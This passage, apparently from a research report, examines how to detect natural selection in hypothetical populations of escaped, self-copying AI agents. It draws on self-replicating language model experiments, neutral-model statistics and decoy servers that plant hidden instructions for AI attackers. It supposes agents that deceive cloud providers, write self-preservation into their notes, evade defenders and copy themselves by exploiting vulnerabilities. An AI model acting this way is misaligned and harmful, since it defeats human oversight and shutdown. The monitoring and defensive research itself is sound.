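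*Decomposing the sources of SARS-CoV-2 fitness variation in the United States* describes a method that uses a family tree to estimate the effects of genetic and environmental features together. The same approach could separate the effect of an agent's notes from that of its host machine if agents with the same notes ran on different machines. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on pathogens.

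### Reading fitness from the shape of a tree

A variant that spreads quickly branches often, so the tree itself contains some information about fitness. Neher, Russell and Shraiman (2014), in *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees*, turned this into a number, the local branching index. To calculate it for one point on a tree, one adds up the length of all the surrounding branches but gives distant ones less weight:

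$$\lambda_i(\tau)=\int_{\text{tree}}e^{-d_i(x)/\tau}\,dx$$

Here d_i(x) is the distance along the branches from point i to point x, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A piece of branch at distance τ counts for 37% of its length, and one at distance 3τ for 5%. An instance therefore gets a high score if there was a recent burst of branching near it.

The method needs much less data than PyR₀, since one tree from one period is enough. Each year, for seasonal influenza, Neher and colleagues used at most 100 genetic sequences from Asia and 100 from North America and tried to pick the one closest to the next winter's viruses. Their picks were informative in 16 of 19 years and close to the best possible in 30% of cases. In simulations, where true fitness was known, its rank correlation with estimated fitness was around 0.5.

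*Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues, including Neher, 2021) later undermined part of this result. It followed individual mutations in tens of thousands of influenza sequences and found that those with high and low branching scores were equally likely to take over the population. The index still picked good representatives of future viruses, but apparently because it favoured typical sequences. A sequence built from the most common letter at each position worked just as well.

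The same study followed 120 new mutations in H3N2 influenza that had reached a share of about 30%. Their average share then stayed at about 30%, as expected if further changes were due to chance. It should have kept rising if most of the mutations had been spreading because of an advantage. Mutations in H1N1 influenza did continue to rise on average. An observer who picks out the agent variants that have grown most will likewise include many that were lucky, and should judge them by whether they keep growing afterwards.

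*Learning the fitness dynamics of pathogens from phylogenies* (Lefrancq, Duret and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that automatically detects fitter lineages from changes in the composition of a phylogenetic tree. According to the paper, researchers rarely identify such lineages outside densely sampled systems. An escaped agent population would probably not be densely sampled, and nobody has published a test of these tree methods on agents.

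### One hundred self-replicating language models

Experiments with very small models are the closest thing to a direct observation of selection among self-copying AI systems. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Hintze asked whether language models could meet all three conditions for evolution by natural selection.

Hintze's models reproduce by writing out a text, their genome, which is also a computer program. Running the program trains a new model on the program's own text until the new model can write it out too. Each model writes one character at a time with some randomness, so it occasionally makes a mistake, which its offspring inherit. A sealed environment runs the programs and prevents any model from copying its parent's weights instead of learning the text.

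An initial version had about 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 43 of its 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 had errors in their code and didn't work. Hintze then added comments (text the computer ignores) to the program. In one offspring the word "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the error. The models could therefore pass on differences, but almost any difference in the working code was fatal. This supports the earlier guess that copying scripts have a rugged fitness landscape. A capable agent would edit a script more sensibly than these models, which changed characters at random.

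Hintze tested whether selection could improve such a replicator, starting with a poor one. It had about 27,000 parameters, and only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its program contained 48 short "gene" lines that together set the model's size and how it trained. Damage to one of these lines shifted a setting slightly instead of breaking the program.

The population had room for 100 models. In each generation, every model could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It used some to train itself and one trillion to produce each offspring, so the original model, which needed 15.6 trillion for training, could produce 24. The environment then drew 100 of all the offspring at random to form the next generation, without scoring any models. A model could gain an advantage only by training with fewer operations, which left more for offspring, or by copying itself more accurately, so that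 more of its offspring worked.

The rate of exact copying rose from 5.5% to 92% within 16 generations, although the population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when each had only 7 to 12 working models. Two mutations explain the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which joined two gene lines and disabled both.

| Model | Effect of the mutation | Exact copies among its offspring |
|---|---|---|
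| Original | None | 2 of 24 |
| Mutant in generation 2 | Slightly larger model | 12 of 21 |
| Its descendant in generation 3 | Faster learning | 21 of 25 |

All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations. If only exact copies are counted, the earlier mutation had an advantage of ln(12/2), or about 1.8 per generation on the log-odds scale, which is ten times that of variant B. This estimate is rough because the counts are small.

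Hintze describes one run of this experiment, and the early generations had so few working models that luck could have helped the mutants spread. But there is other evidence for selection, because Hintze could count each mutant's offspring and see which settings its mutation had altered. Both mutations made their carriers copy themselves much more accurately, which left them with more working offspring. Needing fewer resources to train, the other possible advantage, played little part, since the two mutants produced 21 and 25 offspring against the original's 24.

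### When speed replaced working copies

Selection can drive a population extinct if the measure of success leaves out whether the copies work. In an earlier run, Hintze started another population of 100 from the same original model but chose parents in proportion to how few resources their training used. Eventually a mutant appeared with ruined gene lines, and it used very few resources because it barely trained. In generation 17 it was drawn as 99 of the 100 parents. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population was extinct in generation 18.

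An observer who ranked escaped agents by how many new instances they launched per hour could make the same mistake. A variant that skipped every check might launch the most instances but leave none that could copy themselves. If w counted launches, the covariance in the Price equation would be large and positive just before the variant disappeared. So w has to count only the instances that can copy themselves, even though an observer has to wait another generation to find out which ones can.

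### What selection left alone

Hintze also followed single lineages for up to 300 steps, continuing each time with the fittest offspring tested. This was closer to selective breeding than to a free population, but it showed what happened to parts of a genome that didn't affect success.

One lineage carried a short story in its comments, and its fitness depended only on copying accurately and with few resources. The resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, while the story lost its title, its words became garbled, and deletions shortened it from 2,141 to 1,282 characters. Another lineage carried 100 facts that didn't count towards its fitness. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

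In a third lineage, the genome included instructions for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and Hintze selected only for the score. The success rate rose from just under half of the trials to all of them in 107 steps. A mechanism in this lineage often changed the game instructions but rarely changed the rest of the genome. Because only the score counted, a mutation that doubled the resources needed for copying survived.

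If escaped agents behaved similarly, the instructions that helped them spread would remain while everything else in their files slowly decayed, including any purpose or safety rule their developers had written. Agents that understand their notes might preserve such text far better than models that copy character by character. Nobody has tested this over many generations.

### Which ways of replicating can evolve

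Hintze compares five ways in which a language model could reproduce, and they differ greatly in whether selection has anything to work on.

| Way of replicating | What the offspring inherits | Source of differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights file | The exact weights | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Training a new model from an inherited program | The program's text | Mistakes in writing the text | Evolved in tiny models |
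| Copying the weights with random changes | Altered weights | The random changes | Died out, stopped changing, or improved slightly and stalled |
| Teaching a new model from the parent's output | The program and some of the parent's knowledge | Mistakes in writing the text | Passed on the program well but the knowledge poorly |
| Copying the weights, then training them further on inherited text | The weights and the text | Changes to the text | Untested |

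To test random changes to the weights, Hintze ran 400 populations at four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. In the block-catching game, the working models improved only from 50% to between 57% and 60% on average. At the highest mutation rate most populations died out, but twelve survived because mutations disabled the line of code that altered the weights. Their members then made perfect copies of themselves, and the populations stopped evolving. Perfect copying was an advantage because none of the offspring had fatal mutations, so selection itself removed the variation that further evolution needed.

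Hintze tried only one method, teaching, on an ordinary language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The new model learned from two billion tokens of its parent's output. It could reproduce the program almost perfectly, but its margin over random guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Training it took about two days on a data-centre chip or three on a high-end consumer graphics card. Training one hundred better copies, each on five times as much text, would take one such card about four and a half years.

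The models that can design a replicator are also much larger than those that are practical to copy by teaching. Five of nine leading models succeeded when asked to write a self-replicating program. The smallest of the five had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Hintze concludes that large models are not currently on a path to this kind of evolution, but that tiny ones could already evolve into narrow tools, such as ones that exploit a security weakness.

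In the table, Hintze treats an exact copy of the weights as the end of variation. This is true for a bare model, but an agent that also passes on its notes can still vary. Hintze did not test such agents.

### A rising signal and the effect of a sweep

A single measurement can show that a population has heritable differences in spread, but an observer would need to repeat it to tell whether the population is becoming more Darwinian. The observer could usefully define a rising signal as heritable variance in fitness that grows from one time window to the next.

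*The Price Equation Program* divides an individual's fitness into a part that depends on something its offspring inherit and a part that does not. The variance of fitness splits into a heritable part, V_g, and a remainder. If fitness is measured relative to the population's average, V_g is also the proportion by which natural selection raises average fitness in one generation. This is a version of a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. One can estimate V_g from the covariance between parents' relative success and that of their copies, with the precautions described for the regression.

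V_g doesn't simply rise while selection is at work. If B's copies never lose their trait, the example develops as follows:

| Generation | B's share | Rise in average fitness per generation (V_g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.35% |
| 12 | 50% | 0.83% |
| 24 | 90% | 0.26% |
| 36 | 99% | 0.03% |

V_g is greatest when the two variants are about equally common. It almost disappears once B has taken over (a "sweep" in biology), because nearly every agent then has the same advantage. A fall in V_g therefore doesn't mean that selection has stopped. An observer who began measuring in generation 12 would see V_g fall by more than two-thirds over the next 12 generations, even though the log-odds of B over A kept rising at the same rate.

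After the sweep, V_g depends on the supply of new heritable differences. Neher and colleagues contrast populations that adapt through rare mutations with large effects, which have little variation in fitness most of the time, with populations that accumulate many small improvements, where the variation persists. V_g would peak occasionally in an agent population that adapted through rare, large changes, but it could stay high or keep growing if instances kept finding small improvements and writing them down, as one variant after another spread.

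Each window should therefore be long enough to contain a whole sweep, about 36 generations in this example. If a generation takes two days, one window would take more than two months, and an observer would need at least two windows to see any rise.

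## Separating selection from chance, learning and human direction

A variant can take over more of an escaped population for reasons other than selection. It may have spread by chance or run on better computers. Its instances may have learned something, a developer may have released a new model, or a person may be helping it. In the earlier example, variant B rose from 10% to 50% of the population in 12 generations. Suppose that the population stayed at about 1,000 instances because defenders shut down as many instances as started.

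### Other reasons for a variant's rise

Even if B's trait makes no difference to copying, B has a one in five chance of drifting from 10% to 50% before it disappears. Without selection, its expected share stays at 10%, so if it must end at either 50% or zero, it ends at 50% a fifth of the time. These odds don't depend on population size, but the time needed does. If instances stop and start one at a time, a rise to 50% by drift takes about 250 generations on average among 1,000 instances and about ten among 40. A rise in 12 generations is therefore strong evidence against drift among 1,000 instances but almost none among 40.

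A lucky founder produces a sudden lead that then stops growing. Suppose B reaches an empty data centre three days before A, and both double daily. When A arrives, B has eight instances for each A, or 89% of the total, and it keeps that share. On the log-odds scale, a founder's luck appears as one jump followed by a flat line, while a lasting advantage appears as a slope. Crackdowns also create new founders. If only 20 of the 1,000 instances survive, chosen at random, there is about a 13% chance that at least four are Bs, which would at least double B's share from 10%.

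B may also leave more copies because it has better hosts. Suppose that, for both variants, an instance on a rented server leaves an average of 2.0 working copies and one on a household device leaves 1.4. If a sixth of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are on servers, A averages 1.5 copies and B averages 1.8, as in the earlier example. The difference disappears when the observer compares As and Bs on the same kind of host.

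Learning can spread a trait even when no variant leaves more copies than the others. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites an agent that refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. If 400 running instances add B's distinctive line to their notes, the share with that line rises from 10% to 50% although none has reproduced. An observer could detect this by checking whether the line appears in instances that started without it. If parents learn the line and then pass it on, the rise belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, and the selection term can stay at zero.

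When a developer releases a better model, instances that install it may start copying themselves faster on the same day, even in lineages that have nothing else in common. To check for this, an observer can run the files of variants A and B on both the old and the new model. If each variant's files lead to 1.5 copies on the old model and 1.8 on the new one, the model explains the whole difference in copying rate between the variants.

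But both this comparison and the one between hosts can hide real selection. B's files may include instructions for its instances to look for servers or newer models. B would then have better hosts or a better model because of something it inherited. To check, the observer could offer both variants the same choice of hosts and models in a closed laboratory and see which they pick.

Finally, a person might start extra Bs, pay for their servers or rewrite their files. Instances that a person started have no parent in the population, so an observer with start-up records can exclude them and recalculate B's advantage. Hidden payments are harder to detect because the extra instances have parents. But if B's advantage depends on these payments, it should disappear when they stop.

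### The neutral shadow

A neutral model shows how large a rise chance could produce. The observer simulates a population in which instances start and stop at the recorded times, but picks at random which instance copies itself and which one disappears. The observer runs the simulation thousands of times and counts how often a variant rises as much as B did. With 1,000 instances, B's simulated share after 12 generations would average 10%, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, and hardly any run would come close to 50%.

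The best-known version of this test comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised statistics in the early 1990s to measure how much of a population's history is due to adaptation. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, attach a counter to each component i of a population. A component could be a gene, a whole genome or, for agents, one version of an instruction file. Its activity is

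$$a_i(t)=\sum_{k\le t}\Delta_i(k)$$

where Δ_i(k) is 1 if the component exists at time k and 0 otherwise. If each time step is a day, a version that has been in use for 30 days has an activity of 30. The mean activity is the total for all the components divided by D, the number of components present. A further statistic measures how many components have recently lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful:

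$$A_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_{i:\,a_0\le a_i(t)\le a_1}a_i(t)$$

Here a₀ is the activity above which luck becomes an unlikely explanation, and a₁ is slightly higher.

A useless version can also last a long time by luck, so the researchers needed a baseline for these numbers. They used Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and exchange genes, and ran a "neutral shadow" beside it. Creatures in the shadow have only a genome, a time of birth and a time of death. When an agent is born in Echo, a random creature in the shadow reproduces, with the same mutation rate, and when an agent dies in Echo, a random creature in the shadow dies too. A genome can therefore do well in the shadow only by luck.

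The comparison also gives a value for a₀. Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* found that, in a simulated ecology, real and shadow species were about equally common at activity levels between 10 and 50, and adaptation was the likely explanation only above 50. Other studies of the same ecology had used an arbitrary threshold of 10, which would have counted many lucky species as adapted.

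Rechtsteiner and Bedau (1999), in *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity*, applied the method to simulated bugs that inherit rules for finding food. They ran each version of the simulation at least ten times at every mutation rate. Genomes lasted much longer in the real runs than in the shadows, as one would expect if selection preserved good rules. The real populations also had far fewer different genomes for their size. Convergence among agents would likewise be evidence of selection if the effective number of copying methods fell much more than it did in the shadow, provided that each instance had inherited its method.

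A neutral model should also include the direction in which random changes push a trait. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* describes an experiment that evolved rules for a simple kind of computer, each written as a string of ones and zeros. The rules moved towards an even mix of the two with or without selection, because most random strings have about as many ones as zeros. Selection made the population get there faster and changed some details. Similarly, if most of the edits agents make to their notes lengthen them, the notes will grow longer even if length has no effect on copying.

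### Where the shadow can mislead

The result depends on several of the observer's choices. Bedau and colleagues accept that the same system can seem to adapt at one level and not at another, for example in its genomes but not in its behaviour. How finely the observer sorts components also matters, as it does with copying methods. If every reworded instruction file counts as a new component, most components may last only a day.

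Each system also needs its own shadow, which makes systems hard to compare. Rechtsteiner and Bedau therefore built a general neutral model with five settings: population size, reproduction rate, number of genes, number of possible versions of each gene, and mutation rate. It closely matched the shadows of both versions of the bug simulation. They warn that it fits less well when the population size or the number of genes keeps changing, and both would probably change among escaped agents.

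Infrequent sampling distorts measured activity too. Rechtsteiner and Bedau's method missed genomes that appeared and vanished between two samples, and it overestimated the age of other short-lived genomes. The length of the run also limited how old any genome could be.

A counter that grows with age also keeps rising if one successful version takes over and nothing changes afterwards. Work on Flow-Lenia, a simulation in which lifelike patterns grow and move, uses a different measure to avoid this. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) counts a component's activity only when its share of the population is rising. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), the increment is the square of the rise since the previous sample, or zero if the share has not risen:

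$$\Delta_i(t)=\big[\max\big(0,\;p_i(t)-p_i(t-1)\big)\big]^2$$

Here p_i(t) is the component's share. The result depends on how often the observer samples. If B rises from 10% to 50% in one step, its activity is 0.16, but if the observer samples the same rise in four steps of ten points, it is 0.04. Squaring gives small random fluctuations little weight, but chance produces large fluctuations in a small population, so this measure also needs a shadow.

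Even a well-made neutral shadow, a simulation of the population in which variants are copied at random, can only rule out luck. It doesn't model hosts, so a variant with better hosts can spread more than the simulation predicts just as easily as one with better instructions. A useless sentence will also spread more than predicted if it sits in the same file as a useful one. Nobody appears to have run a neutral shadow for a population of AI agents, although the test would need little new mathematics.

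### Running variants side by side

To find out whether mountain plants are short because of their genes or their environment, botanists grow them next to lowland plants in one garden. Investigators can run a similar test on agents by recovering the files of variants A and B and starting both in identical, isolated networks, with the same model, machines, budget and harmless copying task. If B leaves 1.2 times as many working copies as A both in the wild and in the laboratory, the difference can't be due to B's hosts in the wild, its founder's luck or a person's help. If the ratio falls to 1.0 in the laboratory, the cause was probably something the laboratory removed.

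If the number of copies per instance varies by chance as in the earlier regression example, researchers would need to run roughly 290 instances of each variant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.5 and 1.8 copies. They should let each variant copy itself for a generation or two before counting, because a recovered instance may still have passwords or other advantages from its old machine. Once the difference is well established, they could move a single line from B's files into A's. If A then leaves 1.8 copies per instance, that line is the cause. This experiment would provide stronger evidence than any statistics from the wild could.

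The laboratory may lack whatever made B successful. For example, if B is better at avoiding defenders, a closed network without defenders would show no difference. B may also have an advantage only while it is rare, so researchers should run the variants both separately and together, in different proportions. Finally, agents might behave differently if they suspect a test. They can be wrong about this, as when Claude Mythos 5 took a real network for a simulation in one of the incidents described earlier. A difference that persists in the laboratory is therefore good evidence of an inherited advantage, but its disappearance is only weak evidence against one.

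No one has run this test on recovered agents, because no escaped population is known. Hintze's experiment on tiny language models came close because it gave every model the same computing budget in the same sealed environment.

### The same change in separate lineages

A variant that spreads once may have been lucky, but luck is a poor explanation if the same edit helps in ten separate lineages. In each lineage, researchers could compare the first instance that has the edit with a sibling, a copy that the same parent made at about the same time but that lacks the edit. If the edit makes no difference, the two are equally likely to leave more descendants. The probability that the edited copy leaves more in at least nine of the ten pairs is then 11/1,024, or about 1%.

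Researchers who test many edits will find some that pass by luck. If each useless edit has a 1% chance of passing, about two in 200 will pass. The comparison also has to include lineages where the edit died out, which an investigator working from surviving files could easily miss.

Biologists find repeated changes persuasive as evidence of selection partly because mutations mostly occur without regard to whether they would be useful. Agents running on one model may make the same edit many times because they reason alike, so the number of times an edit arises is weak evidence of its effect. The evidence comes from what happens afterwards to the agents that carry it. Their circumstances can still mislead, since an agent might add a line about large memory settings only after it lands on a powerful server, and the server would help its descendants more than the line did. A fair comparison therefore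 needs siblings with and without the edit on similar machines.

### Parts that stay intact

Selection can also show up as a lack of change. Copies with damage to something essential leave no descendants, so essential parts stay intact while other parts drift, such as the story in one of Hintze's lineages. Geneticists look for this pattern by comparing mutations that alter a protein with mutations that don't.

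Suppose an instruction file has 40 lines that affect copying and 60 that don't. In the surviving lineages, researchers find 30 changes in the 60 lines that don't affect copying. At that rate, the 40 lines that do would have 20 changes, but researchers find only four, a fifth as many.

If the important parts of a genome changed a fifth as often as the rest, that would be strong evidence that selection had removed most of the harmful changes. The same pattern in agents' instructions may only mean that the agents avoid editing lines they consider important. To tell which, researchers would have to examine new copies before any have failed. If the important lines change as often as the others in those copies, and less often only among the survivors, selection has removed the damaged copies. If the important lines already change a fifth as often in the new copies, the agents' care explains the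 pattern.

Conserved parts also don't show that a population is improving, because a copying script that can't be improved would be conserved in the same way. No published work appears to have applied either the sibling comparison or the test for conserved parts to AI agents.

### Natural selection or domestication

In debates about AI in general, scholars disagree about whether selection by people is a rival explanation or only another kind of selection. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between countries would subject AI systems to natural selection, and that this would make them selfish. In Boudry and Friederich's account of his argument, organisations will hand decisions to whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and those agents will tend to be deceptive and seek power. Among animals, altruism evolves mainly between relatives or where others return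 favours. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would hold for AI systems far more capable than people.

Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but not that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition that covers all selection, but his conclusion is true only of blind selection, where nobody chooses the winners. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, and AI companies likewise have reasons to weed out systems that deceive their users. Competition can even reward safety, as in aviation, where dangerous airlines lose passengers. Boudry and Friederich argue that the traits of domesticated AI depend on what its breeders want, so it could still be dangerous if, for example, an army bred it to kill.

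The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in a paper published in April 2026. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry considers these nearly the same as domestication and going feral. Much of the disagreement is about how close AI is to the ecosystem scenarios.

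Müller and his co-authors give the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests it. They think such systems are edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. He contrasts the system with Tierra, a simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them.

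Müller and his co-authors also disagree with Boudry about openly available models. They think that when many users, hobbyists and competitors copy and modify a model, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval crops, which countless farmers bred without a common plan. His comparison seems right as long as each user decides which copies to run, but it doesn't hold for any copy that starts the next one itself.

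In July, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argued that even breeding could go wrong, because people would judge complex AI by its behaviour and might miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answered that breeders had always worked this way, since nobody knew anything about a dog's genes until recently. Boudry also argued that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

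This last argument holds for a model on its developer's servers but fails for an escaped agent. An instance that misleads a cloud company about who is renting a server may keep the server and start another copy there. If its copies inherit the instructions for this deception, there is the feedback between deception and reproduction that Boudry finds missing.

### Once no human controls reproduction

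Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction, so by their own definition, their reply to Hendrycks doesn't apply to an escaped population. They acknowledge that AI systems that reproduced without supervision and competed for resources could become a grave danger. They disagree with Müller and his co-authors mostly about the time before this happens.

Traits from domestication may persist after an escape. A reader commenting on *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them. Agents could likewise go on refusing some requests or stopping when asked. But nobody would be selecting for those habits any more, and an instance that stops on request leaves fewer copies than one that doesn't.

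People would still affect which instances survive by trying to shut them down. Müller and his co-authors compare imperfect control to antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Defenders would likewise inadvertently select for instances that escape detection, but only if instances differ in how well they do so and their copies inherit the difference.

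Boudry expects a drive for self-preservation to take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, unless somebody programs it in. If a generation lasts two days, each thousand generations would take about five and a half years. But Boudry's estimate assumes that selection has to build the drive from nothing. An agent that already understands language could add "avoid being shut down" to its notes in one edit, and selection would only have to spread it.

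### When agents choose their own edits

Boudry and Friederich add that escaped AI systems wouldn't necessarily evolve blindly, because capable ones might plan their own evolution. They distinguish between using intelligence to direct variation, by choosing what to change, and using it to guide selection, by choosing which variants survive. They consider guided selection far more consequential.

An agent that rewrites its notes to copy itself faster chooses the change, but whether the new variant spreads depends on defenders, the supply of machines and what other lineages do. This is still natural selection, because Lewontin's conditions don't depend on where variation comes from. It is probably faster than usual, because fewer of the changes are useless. The population would come closer to domestication only if agents also decided which copies could run, for example by agreeing to shut down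 variants they considered harmful. To detect this, an observer could look for variants that disappeared even though they had been copying themselves successfully and no defender had acted against them.

Edits that agents choose make some of the evidence harder to interpret. If an agent tests ten drafts of its notes and gives the best to its copy, as in agent-directed evolution, the observer never sees the other nine. The Price equation counts the improvement as transmission, even though a choice between variants produced it. An agent might also replace all its notes at once, leaving the copy so unlike its parent that there is hardly any heredity to measure. The neutral shadow is less affected by chosen edits than the other tests are, because it uses the times when instances started and stopped and doesn't assume that changes are random.

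### Conventional malware as a test case

Malware shows why the source of changes needs a separate check. Variants of the Mirai botnet compete for the same badly secured devices, and some remove rival programs from machines they infect. A variant that found vulnerable devices faster than the others would probably outperform a neutral shadow, and it would still spread faster in a common environment. Its essential functions would be better preserved than its other functions, as MooBot's attack functions were. The tests would correctly detect selection, since some variants do spread at the expense of others because of differences in their code.

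Yet people wrote most of those differences, because most computer viruses don't mutate, as Boudry and Friederich note. Some viruses do change their own code to avoid antivirus software. But if a virus changes its disguise each time it copies itself, its offspring don't inherit a disguise that worked, so there is variation without heredity.

| Case | Source of changes | What decides which variants spread |
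|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | Mostly random mutation | Breeders |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model | Tests that people chose |
| Tierra | Random copying errors | Competition for memory and processing time |
| Conventional worm | Its authors | Vulnerable machines, rivals and defenders |
| Escaped agents that edit their files | The agents, and copying errors | Available machines, rivals and defenders |

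The worm and the escaped agents differ only in where their changes come from, which an observer can check by comparing parents with their copies. A worm's copies are identical to their parent, and new versions come from its programmers, with no parent among the running copies. If the programmers stop work, the existing variants compete until one or a few are left, and nothing new appears. Copies of agents that edit their own files would differ from their parents in every generation, even with no person involved.

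Boudry is somewhat reassured that defenders and malware authors have been in an arms race for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He expects feral AI to meet the same resistance, with well-behaved AI helping to hunt it down. But for most of that time, malware improved only as fast as people could write it. A population that wrote its own improvements would not have that limit, so the record of conventional malware is better evidence of how defenders cope with fast copying than with fast evolution.

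## What monitors can see, and how much data they need

Some of the records needed to test for selection in an escaped population would never exist, and the rest would belong to many companies and private owners.

### Who holds which evidence

| Holder | What they could supply | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Start times of machines, accounts, payments, connections | Usually, what runs inside a customer's machine |
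| Model provider | Prompts and replies of agents that use its hosted models | Anything about agents that run on downloaded weights |
| Internet provider | Which customer had which address, and when | Which device in the home is responsible, and what its encrypted traffic contains |
| Software or model repository | Who downloaded or uploaded which version | Copies that instances pass directly to each other |
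| Operator of decoy servers | Every command an attacker sends to the decoy | The attacker's own files, and its parent |
| Owner of a compromised machine | The inherited files themselves | Often, any idea that the machine is compromised |

The most valuable evidence is the inherited files on the compromised machines, but the owners of those machines may not know where to look. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, studied customers of a European internet provider whose household devices were infected with the Mirai malware. Many misunderstood the problem. Some, for example, ran antivirus software on a PC to clean a different device. Owners can also destroy the evidence by unplugging a device, because restarting it removes Mirai.

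A model provider has the next best view, as long as the agents use its hosted models. A harness typically sends the agent's notes to the model with each request, so the provider could compare a copy's notes with its parent's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other AI companies to search their test transcripts for break-ins, as Anthropic did.

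The account that pays for the model may belong to somebody innocent. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, a security company's account of its own decoys, reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on servers set up to look like AI infrastructure. Attackers use real servers of this kind to run autonomous hacking agents against other targets without the owners' knowledge. The model provider would then see a legitimate customer with unusually high bills. If an agent used a decoy as its model server, it would send its prompts, possibly including its inherited notes, to the decoy's operator. A decoy that an agent only tried to break into would not receive them.

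### Why the records stay apart

In one Palisade Research trial, a Qwen model copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, exploiting a different vulnerability at each step. An investigator tracing such a chain outside the laboratory might need records from companies under several legal systems. The companies might not realise they had seen the same population, since each would have recorded a different attack.

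Privacy law is another barrier to sharing records. Prompts can contain customers' private conversations and trade secrets, and European law often treats an internet address as personal data. A company may need a court order, or at least a clear legal basis, before it hands over records. Investigators also can't simply follow an instance back to the machine it came from. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) rules out methods that run code on an attacker's machine because these can count as hacking back. With an escaped population, that machine would often belong to another victim.

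Companies also have commercial reasons to do little. Çetin and colleagues expect even a successful clean-up scheme to be hard to extend, because internet providers have weak incentives. A provider that looks for infected customers pays for the staff and support calls, but much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere whom the infected devices would have attacked.

Researchers can sometimes get useful answers without the underlying records. For *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues sent Google a list of addresses they had seen scanning the internet. Google returned only aggregate statistics on how many matched the roughly 159,000 addresses involved in an attack on one of its customers. A count of matches is enough to estimate a population's size, as explained below, but not to work out which members descend from which.

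### Decoy servers that attract AI agents

Decoys are the only vantage point researchers have already used to look for AI agents on the open internet. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a Palisade project that put deliberately vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses in various countries. To attract attackers, the researchers gave the servers important-sounding domain names and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

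The servers' login messages, files and command outputs contained hidden instructions addressed to a language model. An ordinary attack program would ignore them, and a person might follow them but would take several seconds to read and type. The researchers' own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds. An attacker that followed the instructions counted as a potential AI agent, and one that also replied quickly counted as confirmed.

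In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight potential agents. One of the eight had a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds, so it was probably a person who happened to follow the instructions.

The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, lists 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. Its figures stop in December 2025, before the models that did best in Palisade's replication trials came out. The 14 detections came from only seven internet addresses, so they may represent fewer than 14 separate agents.

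One in a million is an unreliable estimate of the share of attacks that involve AI. Simple programs make so many attempts (more than 156,000 from a single address) that any careful attacker looks rare. The method also counts only agents that obey hidden instructions, and Pasquini and colleagues note that agents are getting better at rejecting them. If the share that obeyed fell from 80% to 20%, the count would fall by three-quarters even if the number of agents stayed the same. A decoy's operator also can't tell whether a confirmed agent escaped or was sent by a person.

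The newer decoys in *Say Shibboleth* require something informative from the agent before giving it what it wants, and they don't depend on the agent disobeying the attacker's instructions. For example, a fake deployment system may require a written explanation of a change before it releases fake passwords. Models write these explanations differently enough for a classifier to tell the models apart. Decoys can also help identify the harness, for instance by responding slowly to measure how long it waits before timing out. In tests, the method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and the right harness out of four 92% of the time.

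A classifier could help to track variants that differ in model or harness, but a 10% error rate can distort the result. Suppose it mistakes variant A for variant B, and B for A, 10% of the time. When B makes up 10% of the population, the operator will count 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% as B. When B makes up 50%, the errors cancel out. A rise from 10% to 50% over 12 generations would therefore look like a rise from 18% to 50%, and B's estimated advantage on the log-odds scale would be about 0.13 per generation instead of 0.18. An operator who knew the error rates could correct for this.

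Variants that differ only in their inherited files are harder to distinguish. Agents' written explanations might contain odd phrases from their notes, which would help monitors group the agents into lineages, but this is a guess.

### What the Mirai measurements achieved

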